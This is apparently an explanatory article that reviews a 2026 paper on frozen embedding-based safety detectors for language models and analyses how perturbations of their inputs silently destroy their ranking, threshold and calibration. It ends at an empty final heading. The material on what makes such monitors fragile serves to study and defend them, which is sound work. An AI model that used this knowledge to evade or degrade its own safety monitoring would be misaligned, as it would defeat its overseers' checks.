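# Silent Failure of Safety Detectors under Small Perturbations of Their Embedding Inputs

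## Detectors that read a model's embeddings, and how they are scored

Companies that offer large language models to the public commonly screen for harmful requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A second language model can screen every conversation, but this is expensive. A cheaper method reuses the vectors, long lists of numbers, that the first model already computes to process the text. A small classifier, called the *detector*, takes one of these vectors, the *embedding* of the text, and gives it a score for harmfulness. The language model that supplies the embedding is the detector's *backbone*. Researchers also call detectors probes, monitors or safety classifiers.

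A detector learns from the embeddings of one backbone. When a developer retrains or replaces the backbone, the same text yields a different embedding. A *frozen* detector, whose weights, preprocessing and threshold stay the same, then has to work on vectors unlike those in its training data. In the workshop paper *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) reported that very small random changes to the embeddings can disable such a detector. Its AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks harmful text above harmless text, fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance. Its mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so a team monitoring confidence would have seen little wrong.

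### From a prompt to a decision

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector of d numbers for each token at every layer. The detector usually needs one vector per prompt. Sahoo and colleagues use the last token's vector, which in this kind of model draws on all the tokens before it. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026), which measures frozen detectors across real model updates, averages the token vectors instead. Some pipelines, including that of Sahoo and colleagues, then divide the vector by its length, so that every embedding has length 1 and only its direction matters.

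The next step is standardisation. The developer has stored, for each of the d coordinates, the mean and the standard deviation over the training prompts. The pipeline subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which puts all coordinates on a common scale. Logistic regression, the usual choice of classifier, then multiplies each standardised coordinate z by a weight w, adds up the products and adds a constant b:

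score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d + b

The score can be any number. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns it into a probability between 0 and 1, with a score of 0 becoming 0.5. Training adjusts the weights and the constant to bring this probability close to 1 on prompts labelled harmful and close to 0 on the others, with a penalty on large weights.

An invented embedding with two coordinates, (3, 4), has length 5, so scaling it to unit length gives (0.6, 0.8). If the training means are 0.48 and 0.84 and the standard deviations are 0.24 and 0.08, the standardised coordinates are 0.5 and −0.5. With weights 2 and −1 and a constant of 0.3, the score is 1 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.8, and the probability is 0.86. If the threshold is 0.5, the detector flags the prompt.

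Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies disturbances. The embeddings from Sahoo and colleagues' smaller backbone have 896 coordinates. In a vector of length 1 with that many coordinates, a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√896, or 0.033, and its standard deviation is no larger than that. Standardisation therefore enlarges a change in a typical coordinate at least about thirtyfold before the detector applies its weights.

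Developers choose the threshold separately, and they do so in different ways. Shire and Kim set it so that the detector flags at most 1% of a stored set of harmless prompts. With 1,000 such prompts, the threshold lies near the tenth-highest score. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, choose the threshold that gives the lowest weighted error on validation data. A false alarm on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity question that resembles an attack 2. Both methods set the threshold from one backbone's scores, so it may not suit another backbone.

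### Why developers use them

These detectors are attractive mainly because they need little computation. The backbone computes its internal vectors anyway, so the detector adds little more than a weighted sum. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) estimates that a detector on the last token takes about 2H arithmetic operations, where H is the number of coordinates, and that a separate language model that reads the text takes about 2PL, where P is its number of parameters and L the number of tokens. For 4,096 coordinates, 4 billion parameters and 1,000 tokens, that is about 8,000 operations compared with 8 trillion. A detector that reads every layer at every token needs more. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that one with 46 layers takes about 377,000 operations per token, still some 20,000 times fewer than a four-billion-parameter classifier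 needs.

Delay also matters, since users wait for the answer. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, timed the copying of one layer's vectors out of a seven-billion-parameter model. Copying added no measurable time when the model handled one input at a time, and 0.067% when it handled eight. These figures exclude the detector's own arithmetic. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, note that a detector reading the model's embeddings can also check an answer while the model is still writing it, whereas a standalone classifier lags by at least one pass of its own.

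These savings hold only when the backbone is the model already serving the user. *When Do Model Internals Help?* also tested detectors on conversations from smaller models by running the text again through a 32-billion-parameter backbone. This requires a full extra pass, which removes most of the savings.

At least two large developers have documented such systems. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built detectors for cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and say their findings informed the deployment of detectors in user-facing versions of Gemini. They favour designs more elaborate than logistic regression because a linear detector that averages over all tokens missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long inputs, while their selected design, which looks for the highest-scoring short window, missed 3%. They also combine detectors with a language model that classifies only the prompts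 for which the detector's score is inconclusive.

Anthropic's system is closer to the textbook case. Cunningham and colleagues describe a linear detector that screens every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier. The system then judges those exchanges by a weighted sum of the two scores. Over a month of production traffic, it refused 0.05% of queries. The paper calls this a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system runs on live traffic without acting on it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the system adds roughly 1% to computation.

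In this kind of cascade, the first detector has more influence than its simplicity suggests, because an exchange it clears never reaches the stronger classifier. But neither system is evidence that companies leave detectors unchanged when the backbone changes. The production detector in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reads the activations of the model it guards, and Shire and Kim say that replacing the backbone without updating the detector is an assumption of their study.

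### The metrics, on eight invented scores

Suppose a detector scores eight prompts, four of them harmful, and flags any prompt with a probability above 0.5. The numbers are invented. Prompt B is the example prompt with the score of 1.8.

| Prompt | Truth | Score | Probability of harm | Decision | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | 2.1 | 0.89 | flag | 0.89 |
| B | harmful | 1.8 | 0.86 | flag | 0.86 |
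| C | harmful | 0.7 | 0.67 | flag | 0.67 |
| D | harmless | 0.5 | 0.62 | flag | 0.62 |
| E | harmless | −0.6 | 0.35 | pass | 0.65 |
| F | harmful | −1.5 | 0.18 | pass | 0.82 |
| G | harmless | −1.6 | 0.17 | pass | 0.83 |
| H | harmless | −2.0 | 0.12 | pass | 0.88 |

The *true-positive rate* is the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags, here A, B and C out of four, or 0.75. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless prompts that it flags, here D out of four, or 0.25. Together, the two rates form the *operating point*. *Accuracy* is the share of all decisions that are right, here six out of eight, or 0.75. Both rates and the accuracy depend on the threshold. Lowering the threshold to −1.55 would let the detector catch F, but it would also flag E, doubling the false-positive rate. Accuracy also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. If one request in a thousand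 is harmful, a detector that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate.

*AUROC* stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic, the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. Equivalently, it is the share of all pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt in which the harmful prompt scores higher, with ties counting as half. The example has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. Two are in the wrong order, because F scores below D and E, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. AUROC depends only on the truth column and the order of the scores, so it does not measure how many requests a given threshold will misclassify, as *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) points out. It also gives no special weight to false-positive rates of 1% or less, where deployed detectors work. Cunningham and colleagues considered the ordinary AUROC unreliable there, so their cost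 study used a version that puts false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale.

*Mean confidence* is the average of the last column, here 0.78. The confidence for each prompt is the probability that the detector gives to the class it chose, so it is never below 0.5 at this threshold. Because the calculation doesn't use the truth column, mean confidence is convenient for live traffic, where nobody has labelled the prompts, but it doesn't directly measure whether the decisions are right.

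A detector is calibrated if, among the decisions it makes with 80% confidence, about 80% are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far a detector is from this. It is the gap between average confidence and accuracy within each group of decisions with similar confidence, averaged over the groups and weighted by group size. Sahoo and colleagues use five groups between 0.5 and 1. In the example, C, D and E fall between 0.6 and 0.7, with an average confidence of 0.645 and two right out of three. The other five fall between 0.8 and 0.9, with an average of 0.856 and four right out of five. The weighted gap is 0.04, which is small. A perfectly calibrated detector's mean confidence equals its accuracy, apart from sampling error, but checking this requires labels.

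Sahoo and colleagues add a *silent failure rate*, the share of a detector's errors that it makes with a confidence of at least 0.8. The detector in the example works well but makes two errors, D at 0.62 and F at 0.82, so its silent failure rate is 50%. The rate can be high even when a detector makes few errors, so a high value alone does not show that the detector has broken down.

### A normal model of the scores

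Eight scores are enough for definitions, but not for judging how much damage a disturbance of a given size would do. For that, we can use a simple model in which the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and the harmless prompts have the lower mean. The ranking then depends only on d′ (read "d prime"), the distance between the two means divided by the standard deviation within a class.

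Draw one harmful and one harmless prompt at random and subtract the harmless score from the harmless prompt's counterpart. Measured in within-class standard deviations, the difference has a mean of d′ and, because the variances of independent quantities add, a standard deviation of √2. AUROC is the probability that the difference is above zero:

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. An AUROC of 0.5 corresponds to d′ = 0, two distributions that coincide. For an AUROC of 0.85, d′/√2 must be 1.036, and d′ is about 1.47.

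That is a modest separation. Shire and Kim report AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99 for their main comparisons on public models, which correspond to a d′ of roughly 1.9 to 3.1 under this model. At a d′ of 1.47, with the threshold midway between the means and equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the detector classifies a fraction Φ(d′/2) of prompts correctly, or 77%. A perfectly calibrated detector would also have a mean confidence of 0.77. If the developer sets the threshold for a false-positive rate of 1%, it lies 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless mean, and the detector catches only about 19% of harmful prompts.

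Real scores may have heavier tails than a normal distribution, or a wider spread in one class than in the other. These differences affect a 1% threshold most, because it sits far into the tail of the harmless scores. AUROC depends on all of both distributions, so it is less sensitive to their extremes.

### Lost ranking, misplaced threshold, wrong probabilities

"The detector failed" can mean quite different things. The table below shows three changes to the eight invented scores, with the threshold kept at 0.5. In the last row, the same eight scores are reassigned so that the harmful prompts get 2.1, 0.5, −0.6 and −2.0, and the harmless prompts get the other four.

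| Change to the scores | AUROC | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| add 1.8 to each | 0.875 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| multiply each by 3 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| reassign them | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.28 |

Adding a constant to every score preserves their order, and therefore the AUROC, but the threshold is now in the wrong place, so the detector flags three of the four harmless prompts. Adding the same vector to every embedding would have this effect if the embeddings are not then rescaled to unit length, because the weighted sum turns that vector into a constant. In the normal model, raising all scores by one within-class standard deviation increases a false-positive rate of 1% to about 9%. Shire and Kim found a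 comparable case in a real update, where the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while the AUROC fell by only 0.0058, so a team tracking only AUROC would have missed the problem.

Multiplying the scores by three changes no decisions, but it makes the probabilities wrong, because the detector is now 94% confident on average and still right only 75% of the time. The detector is then poorly calibrated in the statistical sense. Shire and Kim use "calibrated" differently, to mean that a detector's operating point is where the developer put it, and they say explicitly that they do not mean probabilities.

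A detector's threshold and probabilities often become wrong together, while its ranking of inputs stays at least partly correct. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes an example from outside safety, a frozen classifier that reads the internal vectors of video models and judges whether the model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. On new data, its AUROC was 0.65 to 0.76, which is weak but well above chance, while its ECE on an external benchmark was 0.808. Where the share of "ready" moments (the counterpart of harmful cases in a safety detector) had changed, a new threshold fitted on eight labelled videos closed 92.7% of the average gap in accuracy to the best possible threshold.

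In the last row of the table, the detector's scores no longer rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. It flags both equally often, and no threshold would make it useful. The mean confidence is unchanged because it is the average of the same eight numbers. The silent failure rate also stays at 50%, since two of the four errors are confident, compared with one of two before. The ECE rises from 0.04 to 0.28, but computing it requires labels.

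The "silent failure" in the title is this loss of ranking in a detector monitored by its mean confidence. It is also the hardest of these failures to repair at the output, because moving the threshold or rescaling the probabilities leaves the prompts in the same order.

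## The 2026 experiment that reported the collapse

Sahoo and colleagues presented their paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, in a workshop for negative and unexpected results called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better". They simulated what happens to a frozen detector when its backbone changes. They computed embeddings from fixed models, altered them mathematically, and measured how well a detector trained on the originals classified the altered ones. The experiment's relevance to real updates therefore depends on how closely these alterations resemble the changes that real updates cause in embeddings.

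### Data and training

The texts come from Civil Comments, a public collection of news-site comments that human raters judged for toxicity. Sahoo and colleagues took 10,000 of them, half toxic and half not, using a toxicity rating of 0.5 as the cutoff. "Harmful" therefore means abusive language in a comment section, not a request for help with a weapon. They trained on 7,000 comments, validated on 1,000 and tested on 2,000.

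The embeddings come from two models in Alibaba's Qwen family. One is a *base model* with 0.6 billion parameters, trained only to continue text. The other has 4 billion parameters and is *instruction-tuned*, meaning its developer trained it further to follow requests. The pipeline is the one described above, with the last token's vector scaled to length 1 before standardisation.

The paper is ambiguous about the strength of the penalty on large weights, which make the detector's score more sensitive to noise. The paper's equation adds 1.0 times the squared length of the weight vector to the *average* error per training comment, and Sahoo and colleagues call 1.0 the default of the software library scikit-learn. But scikit-learn's default adds half the squared length to the *sum* of the errors. With 7,000 training comments, the penalty in the equation is 14,000 times stronger than the library's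 default. Sahoo and colleagues probably used the default, which allows larger weights, and wrote the equation imprecisely.

### Three kinds of simulated drift

The experiment alters embeddings in three ways and calls each of them *drift*. If x is an embedding of length 1, and "unit" means rescaling to length 1 again, the altered embedding is:

- isotropic noise: unit(x + ε), where each coordinate of ε is a random normal number with standard deviation σ
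- shared shift: unit(x + σv), where v is one random direction of length 1
- partial rotation: unit(Rx), where R = cos θ · I + sin θ · Q and θ = σ × 90°

In the last formula, I leaves a vector unchanged and Q is a random orthogonal matrix, which changes a vector's direction but not its length. The mixture R is only approximately a rotation, and the rescaling corrects the small errors in length.

Sahoo and colleagues intend the noise to represent randomness in training and the rounding errors of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits. They intend the shift to represent fine-tuning or adaptation to a new subject, and the rotation to represent a change of architecture. The rotation is a loose comparison, because a new architecture often has embeddings with a different number of coordinates, which a frozen detector cannot take as input.

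The equation for noise does not show whether each comment gets its own random draw. The paper states that the shift uses one direction for all comments, which implies that the noise is drawn separately for each one. This matters because a single noise vector added to every embedding would be another shared shift and largely preserve the ranking.

The same value of σ changes the embedding by very different amounts in the three cases. The noise formula applies σ to every coordinate separately. With the 896 coordinates that the paper gives for the smaller model, the noise vector has a typical length of σ√896, or about 30σ. At σ = 0.02 that is 0.60, more than half the length of the embedding. The shift has length σ regardless of the number of coordinates. The table shows the angle between the original and the altered embedding. The angles are not in the paper but follow from its equations, because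 a random vector in 896 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one.

| Drift | Angle at σ = 0.02 | Angle at σ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| isotropic noise | 31° | 77° |
| shared shift | 1.1° | 8.5° |
| partial rotation | 1.8° | 13.5° |

The abstract describes σ = 0.02 as a drift of about 1° on the sphere of embeddings. That figure is right for the shared shift, but it is about thirty times too small for isotropic noise as given by the paper's equation, which is the drift assumed in the paper's explanation of the collapse.

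Each run increases σ in equal steps, which the paper calls checkpoints, although nobody retrains a model between them. The main table of settings lists eight steps from 0 to 0.15. All runs use one random seed. This is a minor weakness for isotropic noise, because the result averages over separate random draws for 2,000 test comments. It is a serious weakness for the shared shift, because the seed picks a single direction, and a different direction could move the scores much further or the opposite way.

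### The reported results

Before any drift, the detectors had an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.90. The loss was under 5% below σ = 0.01. The abstract gives an AUROC of 50% at σ = 0.02, and the paper reports 0.4975 at σ = 0.028. With 1,000 toxic and 1,000 harmless test comments, an AUROC of exactly 0.5 would vary by about 0.013 from sample to sample, so 0.4975 is indistinguishable from guessing. Nearly all of the loss would then fall between σ = 0.01 and σ = 0.02, which is very abrupt for a doubling of the noise. The step sizes in the appendix are too coarse to show this drop. The smallest value above zero in any schedule there is 0.014, so the figures for σ below 0.01 must come from a finer series.

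Accuracy after the drift was 51.7%, or 1,034 correct decisions on 2,000 comments. Random guessing would average 1,000, with a standard deviation of 22. Accuracy and AUROC both indicate that the detector had lost its ability to tell the classes apart. A misplaced threshold could explain the low accuracy but not the AUROC.

Mean confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.73, a drop of 12 percentage points. The abstract's "14%" is the relative drop. Expected calibration error rose from 1.2% to 22.6%. The silent failure rate, the share of errors made with a confidence of at least 0.8, was 72%.

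Sahoo and colleagues conclude from these figures that ordinary monitoring would miss the failure, and that developers should not assume a safety mechanism still works when they switch to a new version of the model. The advice is sensible regardless of the figures, since checking a detector after an update is a small burden compared with running a broken one. The claim about monitoring needs more support. Teams could not track the silent failure rate in live traffic, because calculating it requires labels, and the experiment measures how far mean confidence falls but does not test any rule for raising an alarm.

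### The proposed explanation

The paper explains the collapse by comparing the detector's score with the noise in it. If the weights form a vector w, noise in the embedding adds w·ε to the score. This is a random number with mean 0 and a standard deviation of ‖w‖σ, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The paper defines the signal-to-noise ratio as the squared score divided by the variance of the noise:

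SNR = score² / (‖w‖²σ²)

The paper then assumes that a typical score has a magnitude of about 1 and that ‖w‖ is about √d, where d is the number of coordinates. The ratio is then 1/(dσ²), which is 2.79 for d = 896 and σ = 0.02. The paper says that classification falls to chance below a ratio of about 3, so σ = 0.02 would be just past the critical point.

The formula correctly reflects that noise on many coordinates adds up in the score, so a disturbance that looks small on each coordinate may not be small for the detector. But a ratio of 2.79 does not reduce the detector to chance. It means that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.60 when the score is 1. The noise would change the decision only if it exceeded 1 in the wrong direction, which a normal variable with that standard deviation does about 5% of the time. By the paper's own figures, then, about 19 in 20 decisions with a typical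 score would stay the same. The share of reversed decisions grows smoothly as the ratio falls, with no abrupt change at 3.

The derivation also omits standardisation. It applies the weights directly to the embedding, whereas the detector in the experiment first divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which enlarges the noise. The true ratio might therefore be far below 2.79. That could help explain a collapse, but the paper would no longer explain why the collapse begins at σ = 0.02. Settling the question would require the actual weights and spread of the scores, and the derivation uses assumed values for both.

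### Figures that do not agree

Some of the paper's numbers conflict with each other. The simplest conflict is over the share of comments that are confident errors. With an accuracy of 51.7%, the detector gets 48.3% of the comments wrong. If 72% of those errors are confident, confident errors make up 0.72 × 48.3%, or 34.8%, of all comments, but the paper reports 38.4%. The last two digits are swapped, so this is probably a copying mistake, and it makes no substantive difference.

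The discrepancy in the calibration error before drift is harder to dismiss. The text gives 1.2% and a figure gives 6.1%. The other results help to choose between them, because expected calibration error is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and overall accuracy. With a mean confidence of 0.85, an error of 1.2% would require an accuracy of at least 83.8%. In the normal model of the scores, with the threshold midway between the classes, an AUROC of 0.85 gives an accuracy of 77% and an AUROC of 0.90 gives 82%. An accuracy of 83.8% would require an AUROC of about 0.92, which is above the range the paper reports. An error of 6.1% allows an accuracy as low as 79%, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.87, within that range. So if all these figures describe the same detector, and its scores are roughly normal, 6.1% is the more believable starting point. In that case, the detector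 was somewhat overconfident before any drift, and its calibration error rose about fourfold, rather than the nineteenfold implied by the figures in the text.

The mean confidence after drift also sits awkwardly with the silent failure rate. At chance level, a detector's score carries no information about the truth, so its right and wrong decisions should be about equally confident. If 72% of the wrong decisions have a confidence of at least 0.8, so should about 72% of all decisions. The remaining 28% have a confidence of at least 0.5, the lowest possible value. The mean must then be at least

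0.72 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.716

The reported mean of 0.73 is so close to the minimum that almost every confident decision would have to score just above 0.8 and almost every other decision just above 0.5. Logistic regression on noisy embeddings is unlikely to produce this pattern, because noise spreads the scores out. If the confident decisions averaged 0.9 and the others 0.65, for example, the mean would be 0.83. Perhaps the 72% and the 0.73 come from different runs or different values of σ. The paper relies on both numbers to call the failure "silent". A mean of 0.83 would make the failure even harder to notice than the paper claims, while a silent failure rate well below 72% would mean the errors were less confident than it claims.

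The paper gives the wrong embedding sizes for the models it names. It lists 896 coordinates for Qwen3-0.6B and 1,024 for Qwen3-4B. The correct sizes are 1,024 and 2,560, according to *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a report on embedding models that Alibaba's researchers built from the Qwen3 models. The configuration file for Qwen3-4B on the model-sharing site Hugging Face also gives 2,560. A table of model dimensions in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) agrees, and lists 896 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a smaller model of the previous generation, which may be where the paper's figure comes from.

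Either the paper misstates the sizes, or Sahoo and colleagues ran different models from the ones they name. For the smaller model, the difference hardly affects the argument. With 1,024 coordinates instead of 896, the signal-to-noise ratio at σ = 0.02 is 2.44, and the angle of the noise rises from 31° to 33°. For the 4-billion model, with 2,560 coordinates, the ratio drops to 0.98, and it would reach the paper's critical value of 3 at σ = 0.011. If the explanation is right, this model should fail at a little over half the noise that the 0.6-billion model tolerates. Comparing the two models would be a simple test of the formula.

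### Does instruction tuning make toxic text harder to separate?

The paper makes a second claim, which has little to do with drift. It reports that toxic and harmless comments are 20% less separable in the instruction-tuned model's embeddings than in the base model's, and concludes that aligned models are, paradoxically, harder to safeguard. If true, this would matter a great deal, because nearly all the models that companies offer to the public are instruction-tuned.

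Sahoo and colleagues define three measures of separability:

- The *silhouette score* compares each comment's average distance to its own class (a) with its average distance to the other class (b), as (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. It is near 1 for compact, well-separated classes and near 0 for classes that overlap.
- The *Fisher ratio* divides the squared distance between the centres of the two classes by the spread within them.
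- *Class overlap* is the share of comments that lie closer to the centre of the wrong class than to that of their own.

But either tuning or size could account for the result, because the untuned model has 0.6 billion parameters and the tuned one has 4 billion. According to their published configurations, the smaller model also has 28 layers and the larger 36, and they differ in the number of coordinates. If the stated coordinate counts of 896 and 1,024 are correct and the model names are wrong, the comparison may even be between two generations of Qwen.

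The number of coordinates can distort the measures. The paper's Fisher ratio sums the squared distance over all coordinates but averages the spread over them, so doubling the number of equally informative coordinates doubles the ratio. Coordinates that vary but carry no information about toxicity increase both a and b in the silhouette score, which moves the score towards 0. A 20% change between models of different widths could therefore occur even if a detector could separate the classes equally well in both. All three measures also fail to account for a detector's ability to give useful coordinates more weight than useless ones. A more direct test would be to train a detector on each model and compare their AUROCs.

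A fair comparison needs a base model and an instruction-tuned version of the same model. Zhang and colleagues note that the Qwen3 family was released in both versions. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used such matched models to study a related question. He trained detectors of harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each, an instruction-tuned model and a model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger one. Each successor had the same architecture as its base model. On XSTest, a set of prompts in which harmless requests deliberately contain alarming words, the change in AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027.

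This is indirect evidence against the paper's claim. A detector from the base model could hardly keep its AUROC if tuning had pushed the two classes much closer together along the direction it uses. It does not refute the claim, because Tsatsos studied harmful requests and larger models, and he measured whether detectors transfer rather than how separable the classes are. Shire and Kim describe less favourable transfer results from Das and Fioretto, whose probes, trained on Qwen2.5-7B, lost accuracy at most layers when applied to its instruction-tuned version. A frozen detector can lose accuracy even if the classes remain just as separable, because the tuned model may separate them along a different direction. For now, the claim that instruction tuning makes toxic text harder to detect is based on a comparison that cannot isolate the effect of tuning.

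### Open questions and independent checks

The paper ends with a list of "critical unknowns". The first, the size of the drift in real updates of production models, limits its conclusions most. Without that number, nobody can say whether σ = 0.02 is typical or extreme, or whether real updates resemble any of the three simulated kinds. The list also includes whether other alignment methods reduce separability in the same way, whether the fragility is specific to logistic regression, and whether the results extend to areas such as code safety and medical models.

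The remaining question on the list is whether a simple check, such as monitoring the length of the embeddings, could prevent silent failures. In the paper's pipeline, the check would have to run before the embeddings are rescaled, because rescaling gives every embedding length 1. It would then detect the simulated noise easily. At σ = 0.02 and 896 coordinates, the noise has a squared length of about 0.36 and is nearly perpendicular to the embedding, so it lengthens a unit vector by about 17% (√1.36 ≈ 1.17). The shared shift would be almost undetectable this way, because it would change the length by less than 1% for nearly all comments.

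Searches found no replication of the experiment, no public reviews of the paper and no corrected version. The abstract on the conference site gives the same headline figures. Shire and Kim cite the paper as a report on simulated drift but do not repeat the simulation. An online summary links to a GitHub repository for Sahoo and colleagues' code. If the repository contains the scripts behind the published results, rerunning them would show which models the experiment used, how strong the penalty on the weights was, and whether the noise was drawn separately for each comment.

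## How far a perturbation of a given size can lower AUROC

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a perturbation can lower it only by changing that order. How far it falls depends on the perturbation's length, its direction relative to the detector's weights, and whether it differs from prompt to prompt. Turning every embedding by 1° can push a detector's AUROC below chance, while turning them all by 8° can leave it unchanged.

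### How large the noise is

At σ = 0.02 and d = 896, isotropic noise has a length of about 0.60 and turns an embedding by 31°. The length varies by only 2 or 3% between draws, so these figures hold for nearly every prompt.

Sahoo and colleagues describe the perturbation as 2% of the embedding's length in their introduction and as 1° in their abstract. Both figures fit a perturbation with a *total* length of 0.02. Isotropic noise of that length would have a σ of only 0.00067.

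The noise is also large relative to the variation in single coordinates. A typical coordinate has a standard deviation of at most 0.033, so after standardisation the noise on it is at least 0.6 standard deviations. It is more if the embeddings cluster around a common mean, because the coordinates then vary less. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026), a study of typing errors and detectors, reports that the embeddings of different prompts in a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B were on average only 34.6° apart. If the embeddings in the drift experiment were equally close together, a typical coordinate would have a standard deviation of 0.014, and the noise would be 1.4 standard deviations. The noise would then rotate an embedding almost as far as swapping the prompt for an unrelated one.

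Sahoo and colleagues intend the noise to represent rounding errors, among other things. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured such errors in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters by changing only the numerical format or the batch size (the number of inputs the hardware processes together). In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, changing the batch size moved a prompt's embedding by 0.5% to 1.3% of the embedding's length, depending on the model. That shift is less than 1° and about a sixtieth of the simulated noise at σ = 0.02. Across all format and batch-size changes, 0.076% of the detectors' decisions on prompts changed, and AUROC moved by at most 0.0005.

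Khatri's detectors classified film reviews and spam. He expects safety detectors to be more sensitive, because they work at low false-positive rates on harder inputs. He also did not test quantised weights, which can introduce larger errors. Still, his measurements for ordinary rounding directly contradict the claim that a change of about 1° is enough to disable a detector.

### From noise in the embedding to AUROC

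A detector divides each coordinate by its stored standard deviation s and then multiplies it by a weight w, which is the same as multiplying the original coordinate by w/s. These *effective weights* form a vector u and determine how strongly a change in the embedding moves the score. The invented two-coordinate detector from earlier had weights 2 and −1 and standard deviations 0.24 and 0.08, so its effective weights are 8.3 and −12.5. The second coordinate has the smaller weight in magnitude but the larger effective weight, because it varies less.

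Isotropic noise in the embedding therefore adds noise with a standard deviation of σ‖u‖ to the score. In the two-coordinate example ‖u‖ is 15, so noise with σ = 0.02 would give the score an extra standard deviation of 0.30. How much harm that does depends on how spread out the scores already are. If τ is the standard deviation of the scores within a class, the *noise ratio* is

κ = σ‖u‖ / τ

The variances of independent quantities add, so the noise widens each class from τ to τ√(1 + κ²). The distance between the class means stays the same. The separation d′ therefore shrinks by a factor of √(1 + κ²), and in the normal model

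AUROC = Φ(d′ / √(2(1 + κ²)))

Rescaling the noisy embeddings to length 1 hardly affects this result, because it divides the gap between the classes, the spread of the scores and the noise by nearly the same number (1.17 at σ = 0.02).

The table applies the formula to detectors with initial AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.90, the ends of the range that Sahoo and colleagues report. The last column gives the false-positive rate after the perturbation if the threshold was set for a rate of 1% and is left unchanged. All values are calculated, not measured.

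| Noise ratio κ | AUROC from 0.85 | AUROC from 0.90 | False-positive rate from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 23% |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 41% |
| 41 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 48% |

AUROC declines gradually as noise grows. Noise as large as the natural spread of the scores (a noise ratio of κ = 1) lowers it by 8 points, to a tolerable 0.77. At κ = 10 it is still slightly above chance, and lowering it to 0.51 takes a κ of about 41. The false-positive rate rises sooner, because noise pushes harmless prompts over a threshold that lies far out in the tail of their scores. At κ = 1, the detector already raises five times as many false alarms as its developer intended.

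### Why some detectors are much more sensitive than others

Dividing the numerator and denominator of the noise ratio κ by ‖u‖ shows that κ is σ divided by the within-class standard deviation of the embeddings along u, the detector's direction. A detector is therefore fragile if it relies on a direction in which embeddings hardly vary. Averaged over all directions, the standard deviation is at most 0.033, so a detector with a typical direction has a κ of at least 0.6 at σ = 0.02. A κ of 41 would require a standard deviation of 0.0005, about seventy times smaller.

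Training can make a detector rely on narrow directions. Suppose a detector uses two independent coordinates, each with harmful and harmless means 1.04 within-class standard deviations apart. Each coordinate alone gives an AUROC of 0.77, and both together give 0.85. The within-class standard deviation is 0.03 in one coordinate and 0.003 in the other. Standardisation removes this difference, so logistic regression gives both coordinates the same weight, and the usual penalty on large weights treats them alike. In the original units, however, the weight on the narrow coordinate is ten times as large. Noise with σ = 0.02 is two thirds of a standard deviation in the wide coordinate and almost seven standard deviations in the narrow one. The detector's κ is 4.7, and its AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.58. The AUROC of a detector that used only the wide coordinate would fall from 0.77 to 0.73.

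This can happen even when no single coordinate is narrow. If two coordinates almost always rise and fall together, the difference between them is a narrow direction. A detector that relies on this difference gives the two coordinates large weights of opposite sign, so independent noise on each changes the score a lot.

Isotropic noise degrades such detectors especially, because it is as strong in the narrow directions as in the wide ones. The rounding errors Khatri measured tended to be larger in the directions in which the embeddings varied more, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Noise of this kind produces a smaller κ than isotropic noise of the same length. A test with isotropic noise can therefore exaggerate the effect of rounding on a detector that depends on narrow directions.

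### The reported collapse under noise

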